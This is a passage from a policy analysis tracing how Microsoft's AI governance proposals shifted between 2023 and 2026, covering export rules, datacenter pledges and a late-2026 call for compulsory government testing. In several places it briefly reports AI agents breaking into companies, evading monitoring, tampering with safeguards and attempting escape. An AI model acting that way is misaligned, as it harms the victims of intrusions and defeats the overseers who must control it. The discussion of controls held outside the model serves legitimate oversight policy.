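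Another weakness of relying on home governments is that they may be lenient with companies they consider important to the economy or the armed forces. FATF's mutual evaluations are an obvious remedy, and Microsoft described them as nimble and effective, but Microsoft's three steps include no peer review of governments.

The plan was also more tentative than the blueprint. Microsoft wrote that governments "could" require notices, tests and licenses, and it expected licensing to come only after the science of testing had improved. This was more realistic than asking for a full licensing system immediately, but the plan set no date for the strictest measures.

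### Many overlapping bodies

Two months before Microsoft's volume came out, the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reached a similar conclusion. A regime complex is a group of overlapping international arrangements with no single body in charge. In climate policy, for example, the IPCC assesses the science, governments negotiate under a UN treaty, and separate funds pay for projects in poorer countries.

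Carnegie gave three reasons to expect the same for AI. Governments have to make progress on several problems at once, and the organization best suited to explaining the science may be a poor choice for discussing military uses. Different problems also call for different members: almost every country should have a say in how people share AI's benefits, but a small group can agree on technical tests sooner. Finally, countries can start with voluntary agreements instead of waiting years for a treaty.

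Since AI has uses in nearly every industry, Carnegie also preferred to teach existing organizations about AI rather than create one body to write all the rules. The World Health Organization could write standards for AI in medicine, for example, and ICAO could do so for aviation. This approach would use expertise that a new agency would take years to build. However, it would not produce a body for the most capable general-purpose models, a job Microsoft gave to the AI safety institutes.

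The main objection is that countries can choose the least demanding organization or start a rival one. Carnegie called this forum shopping and thought it especially likely between the United States and China. Companies can similarly move to countries with lax rules, which financial regulators call regulatory arbitrage. Skinner lists preventing it among the main purposes of the bodies she studied.

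Microsoft's plan would have allowed some of this, because a developer from a country outside the agreement could notify any participating government and would naturally choose a lenient one. Private assessors could create the same problem if developers were free to choose among them and every member had to accept the result. The institutes could reduce the risk by retesting a sample of approved models and withdrawing accreditation from careless assessors.

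Carnegie recommended agreeing on shared principles at the start and including rivals where possible. It approved of Britain's decision to invite China to the Bletchley summit. A single world agency would make forum shopping harder, but only if the major powers joined and obeyed it. If they won't, overlapping bodies are probably the best available arrangement, provided members with large markets refuse to recognize weak approvals.

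### What happened to the institute network

Governments did build the network of institutes. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. China is not a member. In December 2025, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The British government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), presented the new name as a sign of the network's long-term priorities.

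The members met in Seoul in July 2026, around the time they completed their first joint guidance. Britain's AI Security Institute summarizes it in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers how independent evaluators should choose tests, keep records and make their results comparable. It also covers how to bring out a model's full ability, because a badly designed test can make a dangerous model look harmless.

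This is progress on Microsoft's first step. If British and Japanese evaluators test a model in the same way, each country has more reason to trust the other's results. But the guidance covers how to measure a capability, not how much of it is too dangerous, so a regulator could not use it alone to approve or refuse a model.

The American institute changed much more. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed within the standards agency NIST and became industry's main government contact for testing, according to NIST (2025). Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that CAISI would pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI while still evaluating safety.

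By November 2026, it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its work still includes voluntary testing agreements with developers and evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it must also oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and help ensure American dominance of international standards. These duties are awkward for a member of a network whose purpose is to agree on common methods.

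The center has also been unstable. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, according to Stanciuc's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). In November, it still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In August, the White House had finished its framework for reviewing models but had not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

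Other countries can hardly rely on American test results if they cannot see the results or the rules behind them. This harms the plan more than losing a smaller member would, because so many leading developers are American.

### The G7 code and the cloud rules

Microsoft's main hope for regulatory interoperability was the G7's 2023 code of conduct. The G7 had asked the OECD to find a way to monitor the companies that adopted it. By May 2024, the OECD was working on a reporting framework, and 49 countries had joined a group of supporters. Microsoft wanted the framework to be ready before governments settled the details of their own rules, because those rules would be harder to align with an international model later.

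The OECD opened the framework to companies in February 2025, and Microsoft was among the first to submit a report. Companies answer the same questions about how they identify and manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers, which makes it easier to compare developers and notice when one avoids a question. But the reports are voluntary and the companies write them, so they cannot replace the official findings that mutual recognition requires.

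The American rules on cloud customers made less progress. They began with an order Trump signed in January 2021, which called for identity checks to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers anonymously. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that combined these checks with the reports on foreign AI training required by Biden's 2023 order. Microsoft cited the proposed rule as an example of KYC for compute providers.

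Biden left office a year later without a final rule. When Trump revoked the 2023 order, only his own earlier order on identifying customers remained. Even a finished Commerce Department rule would have covered only part of Microsoft's cross-check, because it applied only to foreign customers. An American developer that hid a training run from the government could still have rented the chips from an American cloud company without appearing in the reports.

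The EU's AI Act provides the other half of the system, notices from developers, but does not expressly require cloud companies to report the computing those developers use. The European Commission therefore has no matching cloud company reports it can use to spot a missing notice.

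## 2025 and 2026: American competitiveness and infrastructure

On January 3, 2025, Smith addressed the incoming Trump administration in Microsoft's *The golden opportunity for American AI*. Microsoft expected to spend about $80 billion on AI datacenters in the fiscal year ending that June, more than half of it in the United States. Smith called AI "the electricity of our age" and asked the government for help with research, skills and exports. He did not propose licenses for models or datacenters, or a new international body.

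He wanted more money for the National Science Foundation and universities, because companies turn their basic research into products. He also asked for a national strategy to teach Americans to use AI, and said Microsoft alone would train 2.5 million of them that year. On exports, he wanted the government to protect advanced chips in trusted datacenters abroad without stopping American companies from expanding quickly in friendly countries.

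Smith warned against slowing American companies with "heavy-handed regulations." He did not name any, but his next sentence was about export controls, so he may not have meant safety rules. On international cooperation, he suggested only that Trump build on the AI diplomacy of the previous four years, including the G7's. He expected this to make American AI more attractive to foreign buyers.

### The argument about China

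Smith thought the United States and China were racing to get other countries to adopt their AI, and that the first to do so would probably win. He based this on the history of telephone networks. Western companies such as Lucent and Nokia had set the early standards, but China's Huawei then invested heavily, and Chinese subsidies helped it sell equipment across the developing world. By 2020, the first Trump administration was dealing with the security risks of Huawei equipment in other countries' 5G networks. Smith saw early signs that China would repeat this strategy with AI by offering poorer countries cheap chips and local datacenters.

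The history does not support Smith's conclusion very well. By his own account, Western companies were first and Huawei overtook them with subsidized equipment, which suggests that price mattered more than speed. Smith did not think American taxpayers needed to match Chinese subsidies, because private investors would supply most of the money. Microsoft planned to invest more than $35 billion in 14 countries within three years, and it was creating a fund of up to $100 billion with the asset manager BlackRock and MGX, an Emirati investor. But private investors need a return, so they will usually prefer Poland or the United Arab Emirates to the poorer countries where Huawei did best. Smith accepted that development banks and foreign aid might have a role in some of those countries.

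Countries also depend on their supplier more for some parts of AI than for others. Replacing a datacenter full of chips costs billions, while a company that has built an application on one model can often switch to another after some testing. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Smith said Microsoft had banned its employees from using the Chinese company DeepSeek's app, partly because of concerns about data going to China. But he said Microsoft could examine DeepSeek's open model and change it to remove harmful behavior. A country can therefore run a Chinese model in an American datacenter and later replace the model without replacing the datacenter.

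Altman told the same hearing that developers would increasingly design chips, models and applications as one system. If he is right, countries will find it harder to mix American and Chinese parts, and Smith's worry about lock-in will become more serious.

### The diffusion rule and its chip caps

The Biden administration announced its AI diffusion rule on January 13, 2025, a week before leaving office. Officials wanted to keep advanced American chips out of China, including chips that might reach it through other countries. GZERO Media describes three tiers of countries:

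- Close allies such as Canada and Britain faced few limits.
- Countries in the middle tier, including India, Switzerland and Israel, could order only a limited number of chips. Smith counted 120 of these countries.
- Rivals such as China and Russia could not buy the chips at all.

The rule also barred American cloud companies, even those that met all the security requirements, from placing more than 7% of their AI computing power in any single middle-tier country. If Basin, the invented cloud company, owned 500,000 equally powerful chips, it could install 35,000 in Poland. It would then have to build elsewhere before adding more there, so a Polish bank could not be sure that Basin would have enough capacity for it in five years.

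In February, Smith asked Trump to drop the caps, in Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*. He argued that customers who could not count on American supplies would turn to China. He also said that Microsoft's spending abroad supported American jobs. The company was spending $700 million to expand its Polish datacenters, and workers in Indiana were making generators for them.

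But Smith wanted to keep the rule's security requirements. Advanced chips would go only to certified datacenters, whose operators would have to prevent smuggling and stop adversaries from using advanced AI services. He also wanted the Commerce Department to have the resources to approve companies faster and catch violations. This is a form of licensing quite close to the datacenter license he had proposed in 2023, but it would apply to datacenters abroad, and the American government would run it without any international body.

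Certification cannot fully replace the caps. Inspectors can confirm that a datacenter is secure today, but its host government may change its policies later, or smugglers may find a weakness. A cap on chips reduces the loss if either happens. It also keeps most of the largest training runs in the United States and a few allied countries. But limiting sales to a friendly country does little good if that country buys Chinese chips instead. That risk was probably smaller in the short term than Smith suggested, since he had described the chips China was offering as scarce.

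On May 13, five days after Smith repeated his criticism to the Senate, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the whole rule. This eliminated both the caps and the new certification requirements Smith had praised. Companies still needed individual export licenses to send advanced chips to some countries, including the UAE.

### The AI Action Plan and the May 2025 hearing

In February 2025, the White House asked the public for ideas for an AI Action Plan. Its stated aim was to sustain and enhance "America's AI dominance." When Senator Jacky Rosen later asked Smith about cybersecurity standards for large models, he said Microsoft's response to the White House had urged the government to use existing standards, such as NIST's, and avoid duplicating them. He also told her that voluntary standards would help build trust. In 2023, he had wanted cybersecurity to be a condition of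 the datacenter license.

On May 8, Smith testified to the Senate Commerce Committee alongside Altman, Lisa Su of the chip company AMD, and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing. In his written testimony, *Winning the AI Race*, Smith (2025) asked for faster permits, more electricians, research funding, AI education, government data for training models, and an end to the chip caps. Again, he did not propose a license for models or an international body.

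The committee's chairman, Senator Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be for America to adopt a "prior approval" process like the EU's. Altman called it "disastrous." Smith agreed and warned against "preapproval requirements," including at the state level, which he said would slow innovation. In September 2023 he had called licensing, which is a form of preapproval, "indispensable" in some high-risk cases. Cruz's description fits Smith's 2023 plan better than it fits the EU's AI Act, which lets developers release general-purpose models without advance approval.

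Senator Cynthia Lummis asked what would happen if every state wrote its own AI rules. Altman answered that complying with 50 sets of regulations would be very difficult and that he preferred a single, light federal framework. When Lummis asked whether anyone disagreed, none of the witnesses did. Smith had objected specifically to states requiring approval in advance, and his silence does not show that he supported any particular bill to override state laws.

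Smith still wanted some federal rules. He told Senator Todd Young that the United States had never passed a national privacy law, so most large American companies followed European privacy rules even at home. He expected the same to happen with AI if the federal government did nothing. He recommended the "lightweight approach" that Cruz favored, but said American technology could spread only if countries had laws that created a basis for "reciprocity and interoperability."

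This was the closest Smith came to the mutual recognition he had proposed in 2023. Senator Maria Cantwell used the hearing to call for a "tech NATO" in which five advanced democracies would tell other countries which suppliers to trust. Intrator doubted that this would be enough, because countries outside the group would buy whatever AI they could get.

### Chips for the UAE

In July 2025, Smith discussed his essay at CSIS, a Washington think tank on whose board he sits. The host asked what would make a compelling American offer to the world, especially to poorer countries (CSIS, *The Golden Opportunity for American AI featuring Brad Smith*, 2025). The Trump administration's offer was a program to export American AI in complete packages. In October, the Commerce Department asked for comments on which companies should form the export groups and how the government should support them (Federal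 Register, 2025).

Microsoft was already exporting on its own. It lists twelve posts under Smith's name between September 2025 and July 2026, and three of them announce investments abroad: $30 billion in Britain, C$19 billion in Canada, and $15.2 billion in the UAE. None of the twelve titles mentions licensing or an international body, though the posts themselves may.

The UAE total covers 2023 to 2029. According to Microsoft, it includes $1.5 billion for a share of G42, an Emirati AI company, and more than $10 billion for datacenters. The rest is mostly local running costs. Under the Biden administration, Microsoft obtained export licenses for chips equivalent to 21,500 of Nvidia's A100s. In September 2025, the Trump administration approved exports of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips equivalent to another 60,400 A100s.

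Together these equal about 81,900 A100s, nearly four times what Microsoft had there before. If each averaged 100 trillion operations a second, the rate assumed earlier for Alder's chips, they could complete a 10^26-operation training run in about 141 days. Microsoft instead described using them to give local customers access to existing models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. The same computers could do either job, so the American government has good reason to attach conditions to the licenses and check that Microsoft follows them.

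Customers also could not be sure the licenses would continue. Fortune's *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (2025) reported the shipments, and its headline mentioned that Trump had said the chips would not leave the United States. Microsoft called the approval a "first step" towards Emirati access, according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access*.

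### Assurances and agreements between states

Microsoft and G42 signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement in connection with the investment. The name is misleading, because the parties are two private companies. They consulted members of Congress and both governments while writing it. The agreement binds them to meet or exceed American standards on security, export controls, data protection, responsible AI and customer checks.

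The agreement is stricter than a voluntary code because each company can hold the other to a contract. But both earn money when the chips arrive and the datacenters fill up, so neither has much reason to report the other. Smith also joined G42's board, according to Semafor. The main pressure to comply comes from the Commerce Department, which can refuse the next export license. The Abu Dhabi Media Office said Microsoft had worked closely with both governments on compliance.

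In April 2025, when some European governments feared that Washington might one day order American companies to cut off Europe's cloud services, Smith promised that Microsoft would challenge any such order in court and would write this commitment into its contracts with European governments. Microsoft would also keep copies of its code in Switzerland so that European partners could continue the service if it lost.

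| | Microsoft's promise to Europe | The agreement with G42 | An agreement between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the commitment | Microsoft | Microsoft and G42 | Governments |
| What they promise | To keep services running and fight orders to stop them | To follow American standards in the UAE | Whatever they negotiate, such as accepting each other's safety approvals |
| Who can enforce it | Customers, through their contracts | The two companies | The governments, through an agreed procedure or by retaliating |
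| Main weakness | American courts could still rule against Microsoft | It does not commit either government to anything | Negotiations can take years |

Neither of Microsoft's arrangements could make a regulator in one country accept an approval issued in another, or stop the American government from changing its export policy. For a customer government, they are better than nothing, because Microsoft can sign a contract in months and has a strong commercial reason to keep its word. But if the main danger is a decision by the American government, only that government can promise not to make it.

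### Power, permits and electricians

Most of Smith's requests in 2025 and 2026 concerned construction inside the United States. Microsoft's *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites an International Energy Agency forecast that American datacenters' electricity use will grow from 200 terawatt-hours a year to 640 by 2035. The increase averages about 50 gigawatts, equal to the demand of about 125 sites the size of Microsoft's datacenter site in southeastern Wisconsin. That site needs roughly 400 megawatts, which already makes it the state's largest industrial user of electricity.

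The grid is not ready for this, because many transmission lines are more than 40 years old and a new one can take 7 to 10 years or longer due to delays in choosing a route and getting permits. Smith wanted the federal government to set reliable deadlines for its decisions and put a single agency in charge of each application. He told the senators that his company's slowest permit was the Army Corps of Engineers permit for building on wetlands, which often took 18 to 24 months, while state and local permits typically took six to nine.

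He did not ask Congress to abolish the wetlands permit. Microsoft pays to restore wetlands in the Midwest because they store water and reduce flooding, so it would be odd for the company to want a weak review. A faster review seems reasonable if the Corps has enough staff to do it properly.

Smith thought the shortage of skilled workers might be an even bigger problem. He estimated that the United States would have to recruit and train half a million new electricians within ten years. He asked for federal apprenticeship money and tax incentives, and for high schools to bring back classes in the trades. These measures would benefit Microsoft, but electricians can also work on houses, factories and power lines if the datacenter boom ends.

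Who pays for new power lines and plants is more contentious. Suppose a utility sells 8 terawatt-hours a year to its existing customers, and Basin then builds a 400-megawatt datacenter that runs constantly and uses another 3.5. The utility spends $1 billion on new equipment, which it recovers at $100 million a year. If it spreads that cost evenly over all the electricity it sells, the existing customers will pay about $70 million a year for equipment they did not need. A household using 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year would pay about $87 more.

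A special rate for very large customers avoids this by charging Basin the whole $100 million. Microsoft supported such a rate in Wisconsin, and Smith told the senators that the company had proposed raising its own rates. The contract also has to last long enough for the utility to recover its costs. If Basin left after five years, the utility would still have $500 million to recover and would probably charge its other customers for it.

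Even with a special rate, datacenters increase demand in the regional market where utilities buy power, and the price rises for everyone if supply does not keep up. Microsoft pointed out that it had contracted for 7.9 gigawatts of new generation in the Midwestern market, more than double its current consumption there. This helps, but power plants usually produce less than their maximum output. If the new plants averaged a third of their maximum, as many wind and solar farms do, they would supply about 2.6 gigawatts.

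### The Community-First pledges

Microsoft announced its Community-First plan in Washington on January 13, 2026. Latitude Media noted that Trump had written that large technology companies building datacenters must "pay their own way." Smith agreed, calling it "both unfair and politically unrealistic" to ask the public to pay more for electricity because of AI.

| Pledge | What Microsoft said it would do | An example it gave |
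|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Ask utilities for rates that cover its full costs, and pay for grid improvements its datacenters need | The Wisconsin rate for very large customers |
| Water | Use 40% less water per unit of activity by 2030, and return more to each water district than it takes | A plant in Quincy, Washington, that recycles cooling water |
| Jobs | Train local people with building unions and colleges | Courses in Boydton, Virginia |
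| Taxes | Pay full local property taxes without asking for a reduction | New public facilities in Quincy |
| Training and nonprofits | Offer free AI courses through schools and libraries, and support local groups | Classes for students and staff at a Wisconsin technical college |

The electricity pledge depends on state commissions, which approve electricity rates. Microsoft can ask for a higher rate but cannot set it. Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Vows Its Data Centers Won’t Boost Consumer Power Costs* (2026) reported that it was unclear how the company would reach its goals. Outsiders would also struggle to tell how much of the demand comes from AI. In 2025, Microsoft told Senator Edward Markey that it could not yet separate AI's electricity use from that of its other cloud services.

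Microsoft could meet its water target and still use more water overall. If it doubled its datacenter activity and used 40% less water per unit, its total use would rise by 20%. Its promise to return more water than it takes is stronger because it applies to each district. Microsoft can replenish water by fixing leaks in city pipes, which helps households immediately, or by restoring wetlands, whose benefits come more slowly and are harder to measure. It also promised to publish water use for each datacenter region, which would let residents check some of this themselves.

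Microsoft's main evidence that datacenters benefit communities is Quincy, a farming town of the kind many datacenter companies look for. The company built its first datacenter there in 2008 and has since added more than twenty. The poverty rate fell from 29.4% in 2013 to 13.1% in 2023, and the county's annual property tax revenue grew from about $60 million to more than $180 million over two decades. The town has a new medical center and a renovated high school.

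The datacenters probably account for much of the tax revenue. Their effect on poverty is much less certain, because Microsoft did not compare Quincy with similar towns that had no datacenters. Most of the jobs are also temporary, since Microsoft says a new datacenter typically creates thousands of jobs during construction but hundreds afterwards. A town with one datacenter is unlikely to get the steady construction work that Quincy got from more than twenty.

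Microsoft wanted to start fulfilling the pledges in the first half of 2026. In April it extended the plan to Canada with *Building AI infrastructure the Community-First way in Canada* (2026). A May handout, *Building Community-First Infrastructure* (2026), gives West Des Moines as an example of the company paying its way. Microsoft and the local water utility funded a municipal water tower and underground storage there. The utility had once been reluctant to supply more Microsoft projects.

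Many of Microsoft's examples, including the recycling plant in Quincy and the courses in Boydton, began before the pledges. They show that the company can do this kind of work, but they don't show whether the plan has changed what the company does.

### Local opposition and the ballot measures

The campaign group Stand.earth (2026) attacked the plan on the day it came out, calling it a sales pitch that asked communities to "just trust us" and objecting that it did not mention renewable energy. Smith had written about nuclear energy and, in general terms, about clean and sustainable power. In a later open letter, *Microsoft, Your Data Center Buildout Ran Into a Problem*, the group acknowledged Microsoft's significant commitment to stop using nondisclosure agreements, which can keep residents from learning which company wants to build in their town. The group still accused Microsoft of shutting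 communities out of decisions, and linked to coverage of a protest in Lowell, Michigan.

Citing Melanie Nakagawa, Microsoft's chief sustainability officer, Raun (2026) reported in October in *Microsofts milliarder i datacentre har fået lokalsamfund til at rejse sig* that the company was getting far more questions from neighbors. The same month, Microsoft and other large technology companies formed a coalition to deal with datacenters' effects on energy and communities, according to Scott (2026) in the Foreign Policy Journal.

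On November 3, 2026, voters sided against datacenters in nearly every local ballot measure about them. Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

These votes were about the whole industry, not Microsoft's pledges specifically, but they do reveal some gaps in those pledges. Microsoft promised to protect neighbors from higher bills and water shortages, but it made no pledge about air pollution. All its datacenter sites have backup generators, most of which burn diesel. Microsoft told Markey that each ran for no more than a few hours a year, which is reassuring if it remains true as the power grid comes under more strain.

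The pledges also apply only to datacenters that Microsoft builds, owns and operates. Microsoft rents computing capacity from firms such as CoreWeave, and its pledges don't cover the communities near those firms' datacenters. A town voting on a proposed datacenter may not know who will use it. State laws that made every large datacenter pay its full electricity costs would close this gap and keep less careful companies from undercutting Microsoft.

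Soon after the vote, Microsoft presented its pledges again in Quincy, as the industry tried to improve public opinion of AI. CBS News' *Microsoft data center in Washington state brings "a kind of boom"* described the benefits to the town. Smith had written in January that the most important decisions about infrastructure are often local. A town can refuse a datacenter over its power lines or water use, but it has no practical way to find out how capable or dangerous the models inside will be. In 2023, Smith had wanted a federal agency to check that.

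## What Microsoft kept of its 2023 positions, and why the emphasis changed

Smith asked Congress for such an agency again on December 8, 2026. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026), he wanted an executive-branch agency with legal authority to impose safety standards on the most advanced models, as the Food and Drug Administration does for drugs. In May 2025, he had warned senators that requiring approval in advance would slow innovation.

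In early 2025 he had written mainly about competition with China. *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), the white paper Microsoft published alongside his December speech, instead criticizes a race "being run without rules" and cites the loss-of-control incidents of the previous six months. It presents its proposals as building on the 2023 blueprint.

### Smith's response to the 2026 incidents

Smith had turned his attention to AI and cyberattacks after Anthropic developed Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. On his Microsoft podcast, *Tools and Weapons with Brad Smith*, he discussed the model with Rishi Sunak, who had hosted the Bletchley summit as Britain's prime minister and by then advised both Microsoft and Anthropic. When Smith complained in July 2026 about Washington's unclear rules, he was objecting mostly to how the government used its power.

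By October, after AI agents had broken into Hugging Face and other companies, Brad Smith was asking for more regulation. Constantin (2026) reported in *Microsoft's Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK* that he told the BBC a washing machine had to meet more safety rules than AI, and called for global rules with Britain in the lead. Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk* that he made the same comparison with milk, and wanted developers to have an emergency brake and to report incidents. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards* (2026) carried a similar appeal two days later.

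Comparing AI to a washing machine shows how little law applied to AI, and also why that law is hard to write. A laboratory can test a washing machine for leaks and electric shocks against published limits, but governments still had no comparable limit on how much a model may help someone attack a computer network.

### What the December plan would do

The white paper proposes compulsory government testing of "frontier-defining" models before release. Developers would still run their own tests and bring in qualified outside assessors. Governments would set the safety standards, using practices that industry had already developed, and would keep control of the important decisions.

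Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law*, reported that Microsoft wanted Congress to pass a law in the first half of 2027 that would let officials stop a release. Focal News' *Microsoft Urges Federal AI Oversight, Warning Tech Is 'Evading Human Control'* (2026) adds that officials could delay or suspend a model, and that Smith wanted the process to be transparent and open to review by the courts. Judicial review would give developers a way to appeal, which the 2023 plan lacked.

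The plan also covers more of the development process than Smith's earlier one, which would have applied the license mostly to deployment. Suppose Alder, the invented developer from earlier sections, has a system that designs and trains its own successor while the engineers only approve the budget. Officials could start by demanding more information and tests. They could then require safeguards, monitoring or conditions on release, and if the danger grew, limit Alder's access to computing power. As a last resort, they could place the work under stronger public control.

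Smith wanted to put two uses of AI off limits to private companies altogether:

- applications designed to break encryption
- autonomous recursive self-improvement with unlimited compute, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors without meaningful human oversight

The first had become urgent that month. BNN Bloomberg reported that the US National Security Agency had warned that discoveries by leading AI companies threatened the systems protecting sensitive information. Days before Smith's speech, Microsoft and other technology companies had urged organizations to switch quickly to stronger encryption. But cryptographers test a new cipher by trying to break it, so a complete ban on companies using AI to try to break ciphers could leave weaknesses for an enemy to find first. A law would need to allow such tests under government supervision.

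According to Constantin, Smith told CNBC that by 2029 or 2030 "maybe that compute should be in a national lab" instead of a company like Microsoft. This is the closest he came to the idea of a public laboratory for advanced AI. Unlike CERN, whose members share control, a national laboratory would belong to one government, and other countries might well see it as a military project.

Microsoft wanted to apply government testing only at the "true frontier" and to exempt open-weight models, so that smaller developers would not face rules they could not meet. This is a large change from its 2023 licensing plan, which, taken literally, would have prohibited the open release of any model above the threshold. The change removes one of the best objections to licensing, but a developer might now avoid the government's test by publishing its model, the one kind of release nobody can reverse. Few companies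 would give away an expensive model for this reason alone, but a law could prevent it by requiring tests of any frontier model before release, whoever made it and however they planned to distribute it.

A moving frontier is also a poor measure of danger. As algorithms improve, small companies will be able to afford a model as capable as today's best. By then, that model may be far behind the frontier and so exempt from testing, but it will be just as able to find flaws in a bank's software. Microsoft proposes using the time between a breakthrough and its spread to strengthen the systems attackers might target. This makes sense if the bank can fix its software within a year, but many hospitals and water companies take longer.

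### Comparing the positions

| Position in 2023 or 2024 | Status | Latest version | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| New federal agency | Kept | An executive-branch agency with authority over safety standards | Smith's December 2026 speech, as BNN Bloomberg reported it |
| License for highly capable models | Weakened | Compulsory government testing, with a power to halt a release | December 2026 white paper by Microsoft |
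| License for compute providers | Weakened | Certification of datacenters abroad that receive advanced American chips | Smith's February 2025 essay on the chip caps |
| Customer checks | Kept | Checks at several points, from renting compute to using high-risk capabilities | December 2026 white paper |
| Safety brakes | Kept | An externally controlled brake on high-consequence systems | December 2026 white paper |
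| Annual transparency report | Kept | A report on how Microsoft governs its AI | 2026 transparency report |
| Common standards and mutual recognition | Kept | Recognition of other countries' assessments where requirements and methods are equivalent | December 2026 white paper |
| International regulatory body | Silent | Cooperation between national governments | Microsoft's chapter in *Global Governance*, May 2024 |

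None of the eight positions counts as dropped, though Smith came close to abandoning the model license when he warned the Senate against preapproval in May 2025. Microsoft's 2024 plan did not include an agency like ICAO, but that omission is weaker evidence of a changed position than Smith's warning, and he may still think such an agency would be useful later.

The entry for the agency omits some uncertainty about whether it would be new. Focal News describes a new federal agency, while BNN Bloomberg mentions only an agency in the executive branch, which could be an existing one. The obvious candidate is the Commerce Department's AI testing center, which already has agreements with developers. It would be an awkward choice because it also has to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, so the same officials would be promoting the companies' products and deciding whether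 to block them.

Compulsory testing amounts to a license only if Alder has to wait for officials' approval after the tests. Smith's comparisons with drugs and with the certification of Boeing and Airbus aircraft suggest he had such approval in mind. The white paper says, more cautiously, that testing should "inform decisions" about what may proceed.

Microsoft dropped its proposal to license compute providers but kept most of the duties it wanted them to have. In 2023 and 2024, it wanted to require them to secure their datacenters in order to operate. The later certification scheme covered only datacenters abroad, and the Commerce Department rescinded the rule behind it three months after Smith's essay. In December 2026, Smith again asked for a law requiring cloud companies to screen customers who develop AI and to report questionable behavior, according to The News International's *Microsoft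 urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026).

The customer checks are now more precise. The blueprint left open whether the cloud company, the developer or the application maker should do them. The white paper divides them among several companies and limits them according to risk. Basin, the invented cloud company, would check who really controlled a firm renting enough chips for a frontier training run. Alder would check anyone who wanted special access to its model's dangerous capabilities, such as a security team looking for flaws. Someone using the model to write letters could presumably stay anonymous, which would protect privacy better than checking everyone.

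The safety brake now covers more than critical infrastructure. Smith's 2023 brake was for systems like the power-grid controller in the Corvale example. The new one would also suit an AI agent that moves money or manages a company's computers, if a mistake could do great harm. Every agent would need a distinct identity, an accountable owner and a defined purpose, and would get only the permissions its task requires. Controls outside the model would enforce these limits and keep records that others could verify. Keeping the controls separate is a sensible response to agents that evade monitoring, because an agent can more easily tamper with a safeguard that runs on the same computers with the same permissions.

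Microsoft also wants governments to require reports of critical incidents and to set up separate, protected channels for reporting near misses. Pilots report near misses partly because the system protects them from punishment. Developers would likewise be more willing to report an AI agent's failed escape if officials did not treat every report as an admission of wrongdoing.

Governments would agree on how to test models, check compute customers and describe incidents. They would also name national contact points and practice together for severe incidents. None of this requires a treaty or a new organization, so a few countries could start quickly. This arrangement would work less well in a dispute, because no outside body could check whether a government had properly tested its own companies' models.

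### Microsoft's own safety policies

Microsoft adopted stricter rules for itself in 2025, even as Smith asked senators for lighter regulation. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, it had promised to publish a safety framework, and it released its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) the following February. The framework covers risks that more capable models pose to national security and large-scale public safety. Microsoft first checks a model for early signs of dangerous capabilities. If it finds them, it assesses the model in more depth, applies security and safety measures, and then decides whether to deploy it.

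These steps are similar to those in Smith's model license, but Microsoft makes the final decision, which he had wanted a government agency to make. The framework could give a regulator records and tests to examine, but it cannot replace one, because a company that thinks a competitor is about to release a better model has a reason to interpret doubtful results generously.

The 2025 version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* tracked three kinds of capability: helping make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and advanced autonomy. The 2026 version added loss of control, harmful manipulation, and a section on how the company identifies capabilities to track. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to assess both added risks. Microsoft signed the code between the two versions, so European rules probably explain at least part of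 the change. If so, a law changed what the company tested without requiring licenses.

Microsoft also kept its 2023 promise of an annual report. Its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) says the company was working towards coherent governance to "help accelerate adoption" and let organizations use AI across borders. It includes the book on governance in this work. In 2023 Smith had wanted similar rules abroad mainly so that a license in one country would count in another. The policy was much the same in 2025, but Microsoft presented it more as a way to help customers.

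Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes an External Red Team Alliance with 18 universities on six continents. It also covers rules for sensitive conversations between people and AI, and training to help older adults recognize AI-enabled fraud. The alliance should help Microsoft find problems that its own staff would miss, especially in languages few of them speak. But Microsoft set up the alliance itself, so it gives outsiders less assurance than a test by a government or by an assessor that Microsoft did not choose.

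Microsoft also continued its international work. Its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, which answers the OECD's questions for companies that follow the G7 code, cites the Frontier Governance Framework as the company's method for the most capable models. It also says Microsoft reduces overall risk to "an appropriate level", which readers cannot check without knowing what the company considers appropriate. At the UN, Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, served on the advisory body that recommended the scientific panel in 2024. Members served in a personal capacity, so her role is evidence of Microsoft's involvement but does not make the recommendation a company position.

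### What Suleyman has said at Microsoft

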